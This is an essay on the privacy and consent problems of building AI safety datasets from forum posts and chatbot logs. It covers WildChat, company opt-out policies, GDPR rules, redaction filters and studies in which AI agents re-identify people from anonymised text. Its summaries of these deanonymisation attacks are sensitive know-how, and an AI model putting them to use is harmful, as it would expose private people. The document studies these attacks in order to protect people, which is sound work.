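Someone who posts racist threats is harder to sympathize with than a distressed woman on a forum. Hostile posts are also useful raw material for researchers, and Chu and colleagues used posts from 4chan this way. A person who sends a threat can't reasonably expect the recipient to keep it secret. Contextual integrity supports the recipient showing it to the police, an employer or a journalist, because holding the sender to account is a good reason to share it.

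A safety classifier can learn to recognise a threat without anyone knowing who wrote it, so including the author's name adds risk without any benefit. Some authors are children, some have since changed their minds, and some were quoting abuse to complain about it. Labels can also be wrong. An earlier dataset marked a business phrase about wiping out the competition as harmful. People who post abuse have a weak claim to keep researchers from using their words, but a stronger one not to be permanently identified as abusers in a dataset, particularly when the label comes only from a model.

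The targets of hostile posts have done nothing to weaken their own claim to privacy. A hostile post may contain the victim's name, school or address, and copying it spreads the harm. Prompts written to misuse a model can also identify a victim. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many jailbreak attempts in which users tried to extract phone numbers or home addresses. Publishing such a prompt to expose the attacker could also expose the intended victim.

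People who share general jailbreaks online risk the least when researchers collect their posts. They usually want strangers to copy the text, which rarely reveals anything about them. If they object to a researcher's use of it, they are more likely to want credit than privacy.

### Whole posts, paraphrases and seeds

Removing a nickname from a post does little to hide who wrote it if the wording is unchanged. Anyone can put a distinctive sentence in quotation marks, search for it online, and find the original page, with the author's account and often their other posts. A search may not find every post, especially if the author has deleted it, but it is free and requires no skill. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of 182,707 public threads from the social network X involving the chatbot Grok, has this problem. It replaces users' names and handles with tokens but includes the text of almost 1.1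 million posts.

Researchers have traditionally protected people by paraphrasing what they wrote. The American Anthropological Association's *The Ethics of Research on Facebook* notes that a researcher can always summarise or paraphrase, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the public realm ends. The woman's post might become "A relative discovered something private I'd written, and I don't feel safe at night." A search for that sentence wouldn't lead to her. But her sister could still recognise her from a careless paraphrase that kept the letter and the piano stool, and a combination of ordinary details can identify someone too.

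| | Whole post | Paraphrase | Seed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a search find the author?** | Often, while the post is online | Not from the wording, if the paraphrase is thorough | Unlikely, unless the model copies a phrase |
| **What is left of the original?** | Everything | The meaning, and perhaps the tone | The general situation |
| **Who sees the original?** | Everyone with the dataset | Whoever paraphrases it | The builder and the company running the model |

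Paraphrasing may have little effect on test results, since the rewritten hateful posts in Chu and colleagues' study gave almost the same results as the originals. But in a plea for help, misspellings and unfinished sentences may affect whether a model detects the danger, and paraphrasing tends to remove them. A dataset builder can add some similar errors without reusing the original writer's phrases, then search for each finished prompt to check that it doesn't lead to the original post.

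Using a post only as a seed weakens the link between its author and the finished prompt, particularly if the builder gives the model a short summary instead of the post. However, someone still had to collect the post, and the builder may still have a copy. Deleting the originals once the prompts are finished removes that risk, but other researchers can then no longer check the originals. Some studies need to publish very little of the conversations they use. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) draws on ShareChat and two other datasets, but apart from two excerpts with identifying details removed, it provides labels and statistics rather than the conversations. Anyone who wants the conversations has to get them from the original sources and accept those sources' conditions.

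Paraphrasing a post reduces the harm to the woman who wrote it by preventing strangers from finding her, but it doesn't secure her permission. She might still dislike having her worst night turned into a test for a company's product. That objection is weaker than a fear of exposure, and the test's usefulness could outweigh it.

### A licence is not the author's consent

Dataset builders often cite a licence or a website's terms as proof that they may use the material. These documents set out what one party allows another to do with something it controls, but they do not by themselves establish consent. Consent has to come from the person concerned, who must know what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse.

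*ShareGPT52K90K* has a licence that reserves no rights. Its description justifies this on the grounds that nobody can copyright a chatbot's output in the United States, and that OpenAI's terms don't bind people who merely download the dataset. Neither point concerns the users, who wrote half of every conversation. *sharetrawl* states more carefully that its licence covers the compilation and the labels, while the participants and the models wrote the conversations.

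Disputes about permission can leave out the people who wrote the words. In 2023, Thurrott relayed a report that a Google researcher had resigned after warning that the company's Bard chatbot seemed to rely on ShareGPT data. Google denied training Bard on data from ChatGPT. Some employees reportedly felt that using the ChatGPT conversations shared on ShareGPT would have broken OpenAI's terms of service. A waiver from OpenAI would not have given Google the consent of the people who typed the prompts.

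A photographer can license a picture of a stranger without asking the stranger. Similarly, a forum's owner may have the right to sell its archive, and a later owner may use that right in ways the members did not foresee when they joined.

Asking people for permission is often more practical than dataset builders assume, because a test set may need only a few hundred messages. A forum's moderators could tell members about a project and invite them to contribute a post or write a new one. The moderators can't consent for everyone, and the members who volunteer may differ from those who don't. But the volunteers would know who would read their words, and could ask the researchers to remove them before publication.

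## What do users agree to when their conversations become safety data?

Companies rarely ask chatbot users to volunteer particular conversations for safety research. Instead, users accept terms when they sign up, and the company may treat those terms as permission to use their conversations for years, including in safety tests and classifiers.

For consent to count, it should be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. A person has to understand what will happen to the data, be able to refuse without unreasonable disadvantage, agree to a particular use rather than to whatever the company thinks of later, and be able to change their mind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets similar conditions. An arrangement can meet some of these conditions well and others badly, so the question of whether users consented often has no yes-or-no answer.

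### Free access in exchange for two clicks

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) came closer than most datasets to properly asking people for consent. The researchers offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website from April 2023 to May 2024. Each visitor first had to accept an agreement about collecting, using and sharing data. A second box then asked them to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". The researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

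The second box is hard to misunderstand for people who read English, but 47% of the messages in the dataset are in other languages, and the wording that Zhao and colleagues reproduce is in English. Even users who know that strangers may read their conversations may not guess what those strangers will do with them. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of WildChat's English conversations involved writing fiction, including erotica. They followed one user's revisions of the same story over several days, and compared habits like these with the consumption of pornography. The agreement allows such research, but someone who wanted a free story in 2023 probably didn't expect their conversations to be used as an example in literary theory.

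Nobody had to use the website, so the agreement was voluntary in the ordinary sense. But refusing was harder for some people than for others. About 30% of the addresses were in Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. People there had fewer ways to reach GPT-4 than someone in the United States with a credit card. Some people therefore gave up their privacy for something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, although that doesn't make the offer coercive.

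WildChat does worse on the other two conditions. The agreement covers research, improving the service, developing products and sharing data with third parties, which leaves out very little. It lets the researchers keep the data for as long as necessary, and Zhao and colleagues describe no way to withdraw. Because the website had no accounts, a user who wanted a conversation deleted would have trouble proving they wrote it.

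The offer also affected what people typed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a website that knew their names. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged. A few people can greatly affect such figures. The most common jailbreak, which asked for explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times but came from 211 users.

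ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to share after finishing them, and OpenAI's classifier flagged only 0.16% of their messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The two groups differed in other ways, but the timing of the choice probably matters. ShareGPT's users could leave out embarrassing conversations, while WildChat's users agreed in advance, without giving their names, and so had less reason to hold back. WildChat's extra flagged messages may be useful to testers looking for disallowed requests, but most are erotica, and the same classifier flagged only about 0.05% of WildChat's messages for self-harm.

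### What the companies' settings cover

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts by default. The users who "let" OpenAI replay their conversations in its forecasting study therefore include people who never opened the settings.

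The opt-out has exceptions that are easy to miss. A user who rates a reply with a thumbs up or down may release the whole conversation for training. OpenAI says on a help page current in December 2026 that staff or contractors may read users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or improve models. Opting out blocks only the last of these. Even temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't use for training, may stay on its systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

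OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* don't make clear whether the company can use a conversation in a safety test after the user has opted out of training. The terms let OpenAI use content to keep its services safe, and let users opt out of having their content used for training. Testing a model on a conversation isn't training in the usual sense, but OpenAI might count it as improving a model, which the opt-out does cover.

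Until 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude users' conversations only if they had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a change on 28 August and gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the new arrangement as opt-out. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not.

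Neither choice covers conversations that Anthropic flags for safety. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a page on a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that under the policy in effect from 8 July 2026, the opt-out doesn't apply to conversations flagged for safety review or submitted as feedback. Anthropic's *Model training notice* likewise lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy among its training data, separately from those of users who agreed. The exception is older than the 2025 change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said the company might use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, which at least told users what the exception was for. Anthropic's summary of its 2026 changes told people that "you can control whether your conversations are used" to improve its models, which isn't true of flagged conversations.

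ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported in September that Google also trains on Gemini conversations and users can delete chats or change their settings. It found that all three companies reserve the right to keep flagged conversations longer.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on personal accounts** | On unless the user opts out | Depends on a setting that users have had to choose since October 2025 | Yes, with settings to limit it |
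| **Does refusing cover feedback?** | No | No | Not stated by ABC News |
| **What happens to flagged conversations?** | Staff or contractors may review them, and OpenAI may keep them longer | Anthropic may train on them despite an opt-out | Google may keep them longer |
| **Date of the information** | December 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |

When an opt-out has an exception for flagged conversations, the exception may mostly affect people who haven't misused the product. In a made-up example, users who have opted out hold a million conversations, and 1,000 of these break the rules. A good classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 9,990 conversations. Of the 10,890 flagged conversations, about 92% come from people who did nothing wrong. One of them might be a man who asked how to talk to a brother who had mentioned suicide.

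A company could have people check each flagged conversation before adding it to a dataset. That would remove most of the mistakes, but strangers would read all 9,990 innocent conversations. Users also have no obvious way to object, because a company doesn't necessarily tell them when it flags their conversations.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, many ChatGPT users learned that strangers might be reading their conversations. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate ChatGPT's replies for faults such as flattery and pretending to be human. The article drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

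The contractors don't see usernames. But they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that some sensitive details get through. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that this happens especially in shorter conversations.

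Tech Times UK also reports that Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm, so its output isn't a safety dataset in the narrow sense. But flattery can be a safety problem, and Cox mentions lawsuits that partly blame an overly flattering model for several suicides. The project is also an example of what a phrase like "improve model performance" can mean in practice.

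Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, the company didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the article came out. That page says "trusted service providers" may see users' content to improve models, so OpenAI had not kept the practice secret. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Even an accurate notice can inform hardly anyone if people have to look for it before they confide in the chatbot. Gemini, by contrast, carries a line saying that humans review some saved chats. Users who opt out of training should avoid this kind of review, but users who don't know about it have no reason to opt out.

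Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September, two days after Cox's article. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. If the case goes ahead, the outcome may largely depend on whether a help page counts as informing users.

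### A newspaper asks for 20 million conversations

Stored conversations can also reach people neither the user nor the company had in mind. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its journalism. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports that the newspaper demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations to look for attempts to get around its paywall. They were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so nearly all would have been unrelated to the dispute. The newspaper had earlier demanded 1.4 billion conversations.

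OpenAI says it offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, and that the newspaper refused. By November 2025 it was taking steps to comply with a court order while continuing to appeal. It planned to remove identifying details first, and only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the result. This is one party's account of a bitter case, and a court has good reason not to let a company withhold relevant evidence just because its customers typed it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the publishers in the lawsuit were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling.

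Someone who asked ChatGPT in 2023 about a rash had little reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers would receive the conversation. OpenAI does warn in its policies that it may have to keep or disclose data for legal reasons, and that a buyer may receive users' data if the company is sold or goes bankrupt. Users who accepted those terms agreed to this possibility only nominally. Companies can't promise to keep conversations from a court, but they can store fewer of them and delete them sooner. A conversation that Anthropic keeps for five years is open to legal demands for about 60 times as long as one it deletes after 30 days.

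A researcher who keeps the original conversations from a safety dataset after finishing a test may later have to give them to someone else, regardless of what the consent form said about research.

### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, a company needs at least one of six legal bases to use personal data, and consent is only one of them. A setting that is on by default can't count as consent, because the law requires a clear positive act. A company that trains on conversations by default therefore needs a different basis, usually "legitimate interests". It has to identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the users' own interests don't outweigh it.

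Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, the company asks for consent before it uses people's past chats to personalise adverts, but people who don't want it to train models on their chats have to opt out. Many people would probably prefer the reverse, since an advert based on their chats may bother them less than a contractor reading those chats. The policy also states that users can object to anything OpenAI does on the basis of legitimate interests.

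The evidence on realism is legally relevant to whether a company needs the data. If public conversations or synthetic prompts would work almost as well, the company will struggle to show that it needs a million private conversations. OpenAI's results with WildChat make that need harder to show for ordinary chat than for agents.

A separate rule, purpose limitation, prevents an organisation that collected data for one purpose from reusing it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are connected, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards are in place. Checking conversations for abuse is a natural part of running a chatbot, but publishing them as a benchmark is much further from why people use one. The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research if researchers protect the people concerned.

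The law is stricter about sensitive data, which includes information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. To use it, a company can't rely on legitimate interests alone and needs explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. Safety testers most want conversations about suicide, abuse and extremism, which are full of sensitive data. Companies also can't easily filter out sensitive data, since a user may mention a diagnosis while asking for a recipe.

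An organisation must tell people who will receive their data, whatever its legal basis for using it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this duty in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The Board argued that Deloitte couldn't tell who had written the comments.

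The court rejected that defence. As Constantin explains, the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on what that organisation knows rather than on what the recipient could find out. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, which are almost the same as the GDPR's. OpenAI therefore can't excuse a lack of notice by saying that its contractors see no usernames.

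Constantin presents the ruling as settling the important part of Project Lily. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI did have a help page, and the ruling doesn't establish how prominent a notice has to be. The court also accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. A company that sends conversations to outside researchers might use this to argue that they have few duties of their own, even though it still has to tell its users about the researchers.

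Italy's data protection authority tried to enforce these rules against OpenAI in December 2024. It fined the company €15 million, including €9 million for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run public information on Italian television and radio for six months. The fine reflects one regulator's reading of the law, and OpenAI said it would appeal, so it may not establish what the law requires.

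The rules may also become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, as long as people can object. The amendments would also make allowances for sensitive data that remains in a training set after a company has tried to remove it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the proposal and could change its wording. Under the proposed wording, companies would still have to tell people what happens to their conversations.

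### People who never agreed

The man who asked about his brother could have read every policy and chosen every setting with care, but his brother had no chance to agree or refuse. The conversation may include the brother's name and details of his drinking and suicidal thoughts, and he probably doesn't know that it exists. Users can't consent on behalf of the people they discuss, so even a perfect agreement with users wouldn't solve this problem.

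OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". This is sensible advice about their own lives, but it protects other people only if users care as much about those people's privacy as their own. Following it would also stop the man from getting useful help, since he can't ask what to say to his brother without describing what is wrong. The GDPR gives the brother rights over information about him, wherever it came from. But the company doesn't have to inform him if telling people would take disproportionate effort, and finding everyone whom users mention surely would. In practice, his privacy depends on whether the company removes the details that identify him or leaves the conversation out of the dataset.

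A dataset builder can reduce this harm more easily than a company can. The builder can exclude conversations that focus on a named private person, or use them only as seeds and change the circumstances.

Children may press the button without understanding what it does. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and requires a parent's permission for those under 18. When a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can decide whether OpenAI may train on the teenager's conversations. This follows the usual idea that parents consent for their children, but it works badly for a 15-year-old who asks about violence at home, because the parent who decides may be the one committing the violence.

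Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports another proposed class action, filed in a California federal court on 13 October 2026. It alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained models on it. An age limit in the terms doesn't keep children's conversations out of a dataset. WildChat didn't require an account, so its builders had little way of knowing which users were children. Builders can look for signs such as homework or a stated age and remove those conversations, but they will miss many. Removing children's conversations also means that nobody tests whether a chatbot treats distressed children well. Conversations written by child-protection specialists are a better way to fill that gap than conversations from children who never understood the terms.

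### Should safety work need fresh consent?

Companies have a serious argument for using conversations without asking users again. Someone planning a fraud or an attack won't agree to help train the classifier that would catch them. If an opt-out covered every use, the people most likely to misuse a chatbot could easily keep their conversations out of the data. The resulting harm would fall on everyone else, including people who have never used the product.

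Relying on volunteers can also mislead testers. Suppose 1% of users discuss suicide, and 20% of them agree to share their conversations, compared with 50% of other users. Only about 0.4% of the volunteers would then be people who discuss suicide.

| | All users | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| **Discuss suicide** | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| **Do not** | 990,000 | 495,000 |
| **Share who discuss suicide** | 1.0% | 0.4% |

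A tester who looked only at volunteers' conversations would underestimate how common the subject is by more than half. Automated counts across all users could correct the percentage without anyone reading the conversations, but they couldn't show whether the people who refused write differently, for instance because they are more ashamed or in greater danger.

On the other side, people tell a chatbot things because they expect them to stay private. Using their words for another purpose breaks that expectation even if nobody identifies the writer. It may also stop people from asking for help, though it is hard to know how many. Careful users already hear advice to hold back. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News that there was "very little transparency" about what companies do with training data, and recommended opting out and using temporary chats. If people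 in crisis follow such advice by not mentioning the crisis, they get worse answers, and the dataset lacks the conversations that are most needed.

Permission to investigate a flagged conversation shouldn't automatically include permission to keep it as a training example. The argument about protecting others is strongest when a company needs to prevent a specific harm. If a user describes a plan to kill a neighbour, someone at the company should read the conversation, regardless of the user's settings, because a particular person is in danger and reading other conversations wouldn't help. That reason weakens once the danger has passed. A classifier trained on 100,000 conversations will be about as good with 99,999, so the company can hardly claim to need this one for the next five years.

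A company could at least ask users about safety and product improvement separately. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic presented a single choice that covered both improving Claude and strengthening its safeguards against scams and abuse. Users can't agree to help prevent scams without also agreeing to help build a commercial product. Separate settings would be easy to provide, and more people might accept the one for safety, especially if the company promised to keep their conversations for less time and not to publish them. The company could still make an exception for confirmed abuse, but it should tell people when it keeps their conversations under that exception, unless doing so would put someone at risk. The man who asked about his brother could then point out that the classifier was wrong.

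## Can personal details be removed, and can synthetic data still reveal them?

Companies that reuse people's conversations without asking again usually promise to remove personal details first. If that worked perfectly, the man who asked about his brother and the brother himself would both have much less to complain about. Software does most of this work, known as redaction, because otherwise strangers would have to read every conversation.

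### How a redaction filter works

In April 2026 OpenAI released a free redaction model called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. The filter looks for eight kinds of detail: the names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

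It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token one of 33 labels. One label means the token isn't personal, and the other 32 combine the eight kinds of detail with four positions (the start, middle or end of a detail, or a single-token detail). A second step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the filter less likely to mask only half of a phone number. Users can adjust this step, and a stricter setting misses fewer details but masks more harmless text.

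A message might begin, "My brother Daniel Reyes is a vet in Millbrook, and he's been drinking since his diagnosis." The filter would probably mask the name and might mask the town. It would leave the job, the drinking and the diagnosis, because it has no category for them.

In the filter's model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, OpenAI (2026) reports a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0% on a large set of synthetic text in six languages. Precision is the share of masked tokens that were personal, and recall is the share of personal tokens that the filter masked. OpenAI also gives corrected figures of 96.8% and 98.1%, because another model judged that the filter had found about 10,000 personal details that the test's labels had missed. People checked 100 of these cases and agreed with the model on all of them.

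Recall matters more for privacy, and it depends heavily on context. In a set of short English examples, the filter caught 86% of details when a clue such as "my home number is" came first, but 58% without one. Without clues, it caught only 32% of phone numbers and 21% of addresses. The personal details that reportedly got through to Project Lily's contractors were also in short texts.

The filter may also miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions. In synthetic tests in 13 languages outside the main benchmark, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. The filter may therefore protect people least when their names and languages were rare in its training data. According to its model card, it is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

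Outside tests give lower figures. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. Recall was 85% on general synthetic text and 82% on medical text, but 49% on English financial documents, where the filter tended to miss details such as employers' names. It was especially poor at spotting names in Arabic and Cyrillic scripts. That result probably exaggerates the problem, because the names came from news and encyclopedia text, and the filter is meant to leave public figures' names in place.

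Recall also depends on which details a benchmark labels as personal. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a widely used benchmark from the publisher of OpenAI's main test set. They rejected 59% to 86% of the identifiers in five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the number was. For example, a string of letters and digits was labelled a passport number in a sentence that only reminded someone to bring it. Two judge models agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of the disputed cases, so neither set of labels is clearly right.

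### Small error rates in large datasets

In a made-up dataset of a million conversations, 50,000 contain three identifiers each, and a filter has a 96% chance of catching each identifier, independent of the others. The chance that it catches all three in a conversation is 0.96³, or about 88.5%, so about 5,760 conversations would still contain at least one identifier.

| Share of identifiers caught (illustrative) | Conversations with at least one left |
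|---|---|
| 99% | 1,490 |
| 98% | 2,940 |
| 96% | 5,760 |
| 85% | 19,290 |
| 58% | 40,240 |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a filter that doesn't recognise a name once may miss it every time. At 96% recall, the filter misses 6,000 of the 150,000 identifiers. If the errors are independent, nearly all the affected conversations reveal a single detail. If they cluster completely, only 2,000 conversations are affected, but each reveals all three of its identifiers, perhaps a name, an address and a phone number. Counting affected conversations would make a filter with clustered errors look better, although it is worse for those 2,000 people.

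WildChat's builders tried to remove personal details with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that relies largely on rules. When Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a different detector on a sample of 5,000 English conversations, it still found apparent personal details in more than 70% of users' queries. Almost 15% touched on sensitive topics that these detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

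As with ShareGPT, the true share is probably lower, because many of the names may be fictional. But the researchers also found a real passport number, as well as personal details in about half of translation requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents. A filter can't reliably distinguish a fictional character's name in a story from a real person's.

### Identifying people without their names

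Even a filter with perfect recall would leave the vet's job and diagnosis in the text. If Millbrook has 20,000 adults, 15 of them vets, and only one of those vets has multiple sclerosis, then his town, job and diagnosis together identify him. Researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an early finding that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Until recently, though, identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours, and most people were safe because nobody would bother.

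Lermen and colleagues tested whether models have removed that protection. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They gave an AI agent with web search a model-written summary of each person's posts, with names, usernames and links removed. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. However, people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding, so they are probably easier to find than most anonymous users.

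In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews in which 1,250 people describe how they use AI at work, with identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reported matches for 6 of 24 scientists who had mentioned specific projects, and Lermen and colleagues matched 9 of 33. Wen and Li later searched all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 probable matches in *AgentDoxx* (2026). The lower rate makes sense, because a scientist who describes a published experiment is much easier to trace than an office worker. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, since the dataset contains no identities to check them against.

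Wen and Li built a test with known answers to measure how often models could identify people from interviews. They took 822 people who had identified themselves on Reddit, collected facts about them from public web pages, and had a model write an imaginary interview with each one. The best models named the right person about 48% of the time. Some models needed no web search because they had learned enough about the people in training.

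In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary ChatGPT conversations and search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave them all to an agent, which named one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm the person's identity because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew.

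| Study | Material | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users who had published their identity | 226 (67%) |
| | 33 interviewed scientists | 9 (27%), in the researchers' judgement |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | 43 (3.4%), in the researchers' judgement |
| | 822 synthetic interviews about real people | 47–48% for the best models |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories, chosen because they were rich in clues | 10 (25%) |
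| | 30 ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 people | 1 person |

Identification rates vary too much to estimate one for chatbot users in general, and the highest come from people with a large public presence. The most relevant evidence is a single case from real chatbot conversations, which shows that identification is possible but doesn't show that it is common. But datasets stay in circulation for years while models improve, so a builder who publishes conversations today has to consider what future models will be able to do with them.

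Ordinary redaction offers little protection against these attacks. Wen and Li used Presidio to mask the named people, places and organisations in 143 of their synthetic interviews, in each of which at least one of 12 model set-ups had already found the right person. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still succeeded in 85% of the interviews. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases about someone's work.

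A more promising defence is to learn from the attacks. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the passages that had let attackers identify people. Removing those passages changed 2.6% of the characters and cut the attacks' average success rate to 35%. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, although some attackers dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Both methods could spoil a safety test by removing or changing details that determine the right answer, such as an illness that makes someone's medicine dangerous.

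Naming the wrong person is also a danger. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right person's name appeared in the search results but the model did not pick that person. In 82% of those cases, it named another specific person instead. With a safety dataset, a mistake like that could attribute a request for a weapon to someone who never made it.

### What a relative or an advertiser could learn

Someone who already knows the vet can recognise him without a web search. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a person's original record an attacker could learn by using three known facts about them to find the best match in a redacted dataset. A brother's relatives or employer could easily know three such facts. On patient descriptions from medical exam questions, a commercial redaction tool left 74% of the information exposed.

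Chat logs can also reveal personal information without naming anyone. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had a model guess each person's country, gender and age group. The model's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

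The model's errors followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, apparently because it associated technical questions with men, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advertiser or employer using such guesses would learn accurate information about some people and act on false information about others. Redaction can do little to prevent either problem, because the clues are in what people write about and how they write.

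### How a hashed address links conversations

WildChat includes a hashed version of each user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Hashing turns an address into a random-looking string of characters, but the same address always produces the same string. Anyone with the dataset can therefore group all the conversations from one connection without knowing the address.

This makes indirect clues much more useful. A user might mention being a vet in March, complain about Millbrook's buses in April and ask about multiple sclerosis in May. Together, the three conversations may identify the user even though none does alone. Hashes presumably also helped Gupta and colleagues follow one person's revisions of a story over several days. The grouping is imperfect because a family or a whole university may share an address, and a person's address can change.

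An ordinary hash may not even hide the IP address. The older and still common format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash every one and look for a match. Builders can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the hash, but the hashes would still link conversations from the same address. Giving every conversation a new random code would prevent that too, but researchers could then no longer use the hashes to take only one conversation per address, as Mireshghallah and colleagues did to keep a few heavy users from dominating their sample.

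### Three kinds of synthetic data

If redaction is unreliable, a dataset builder might prefer to publish only synthetic prompts to avoid releasing personal data. Synthetic prompts may still contain personal data, depending on the data used to train or prompt the model that generated them.

A model given only a written policy has not been shown any of the company's conversations. If it is asked to write a fraudulent letter, it may invent a victim who happens to share a real person's name, or repeat something about a real person from its original training data. Builders should check for both, but the risk to any particular user is very low.

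Synthetic prompts based on real seeds can still identify people. A model wrote every word of Wen and Li's interviews, and the conversations never took place, but models could name the real person behind nearly half of them because the facts came from that person's life. Wen and Li decided not to publish the interviews for this reason. Rewording the vet's message therefore isn't enough, and the builder also has to change the job, the town or the illness.

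The third method is to train a model on private text and then have it generate new examples. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, especially text that appears several times, and may reproduce them later. This method may therefore reveal private details even though, unlike with seeds, no finished prompt corresponds to a particular conversation. Xin and colleagues found that an attacker could recover 48% of the information from synthetic text made this way without further protection, though some of that may reflect facts that many records share rather than memorisation.

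### Testing for memorised text

Researchers test for memorisation by planting made-up passages, called canaries, in the training data and holding back similar passages for comparison. If an attacker can tell which passages were included, the model or its output has leaked something about them, and real private text could leak in the same way.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, applied this idea to attackers who see only the synthetic text. They trained a model on film reviews or news articles, had it generate new ones, and looked for traces of particular training texts. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, their attack would identify the training text 71% of the time for reviews and 66% for news, compared with 50% for guessing. The synthetic text offered some protection, since a canary had to appear eight times as often in the training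 data to be as exposed as it would be to an attacker with access to the model.

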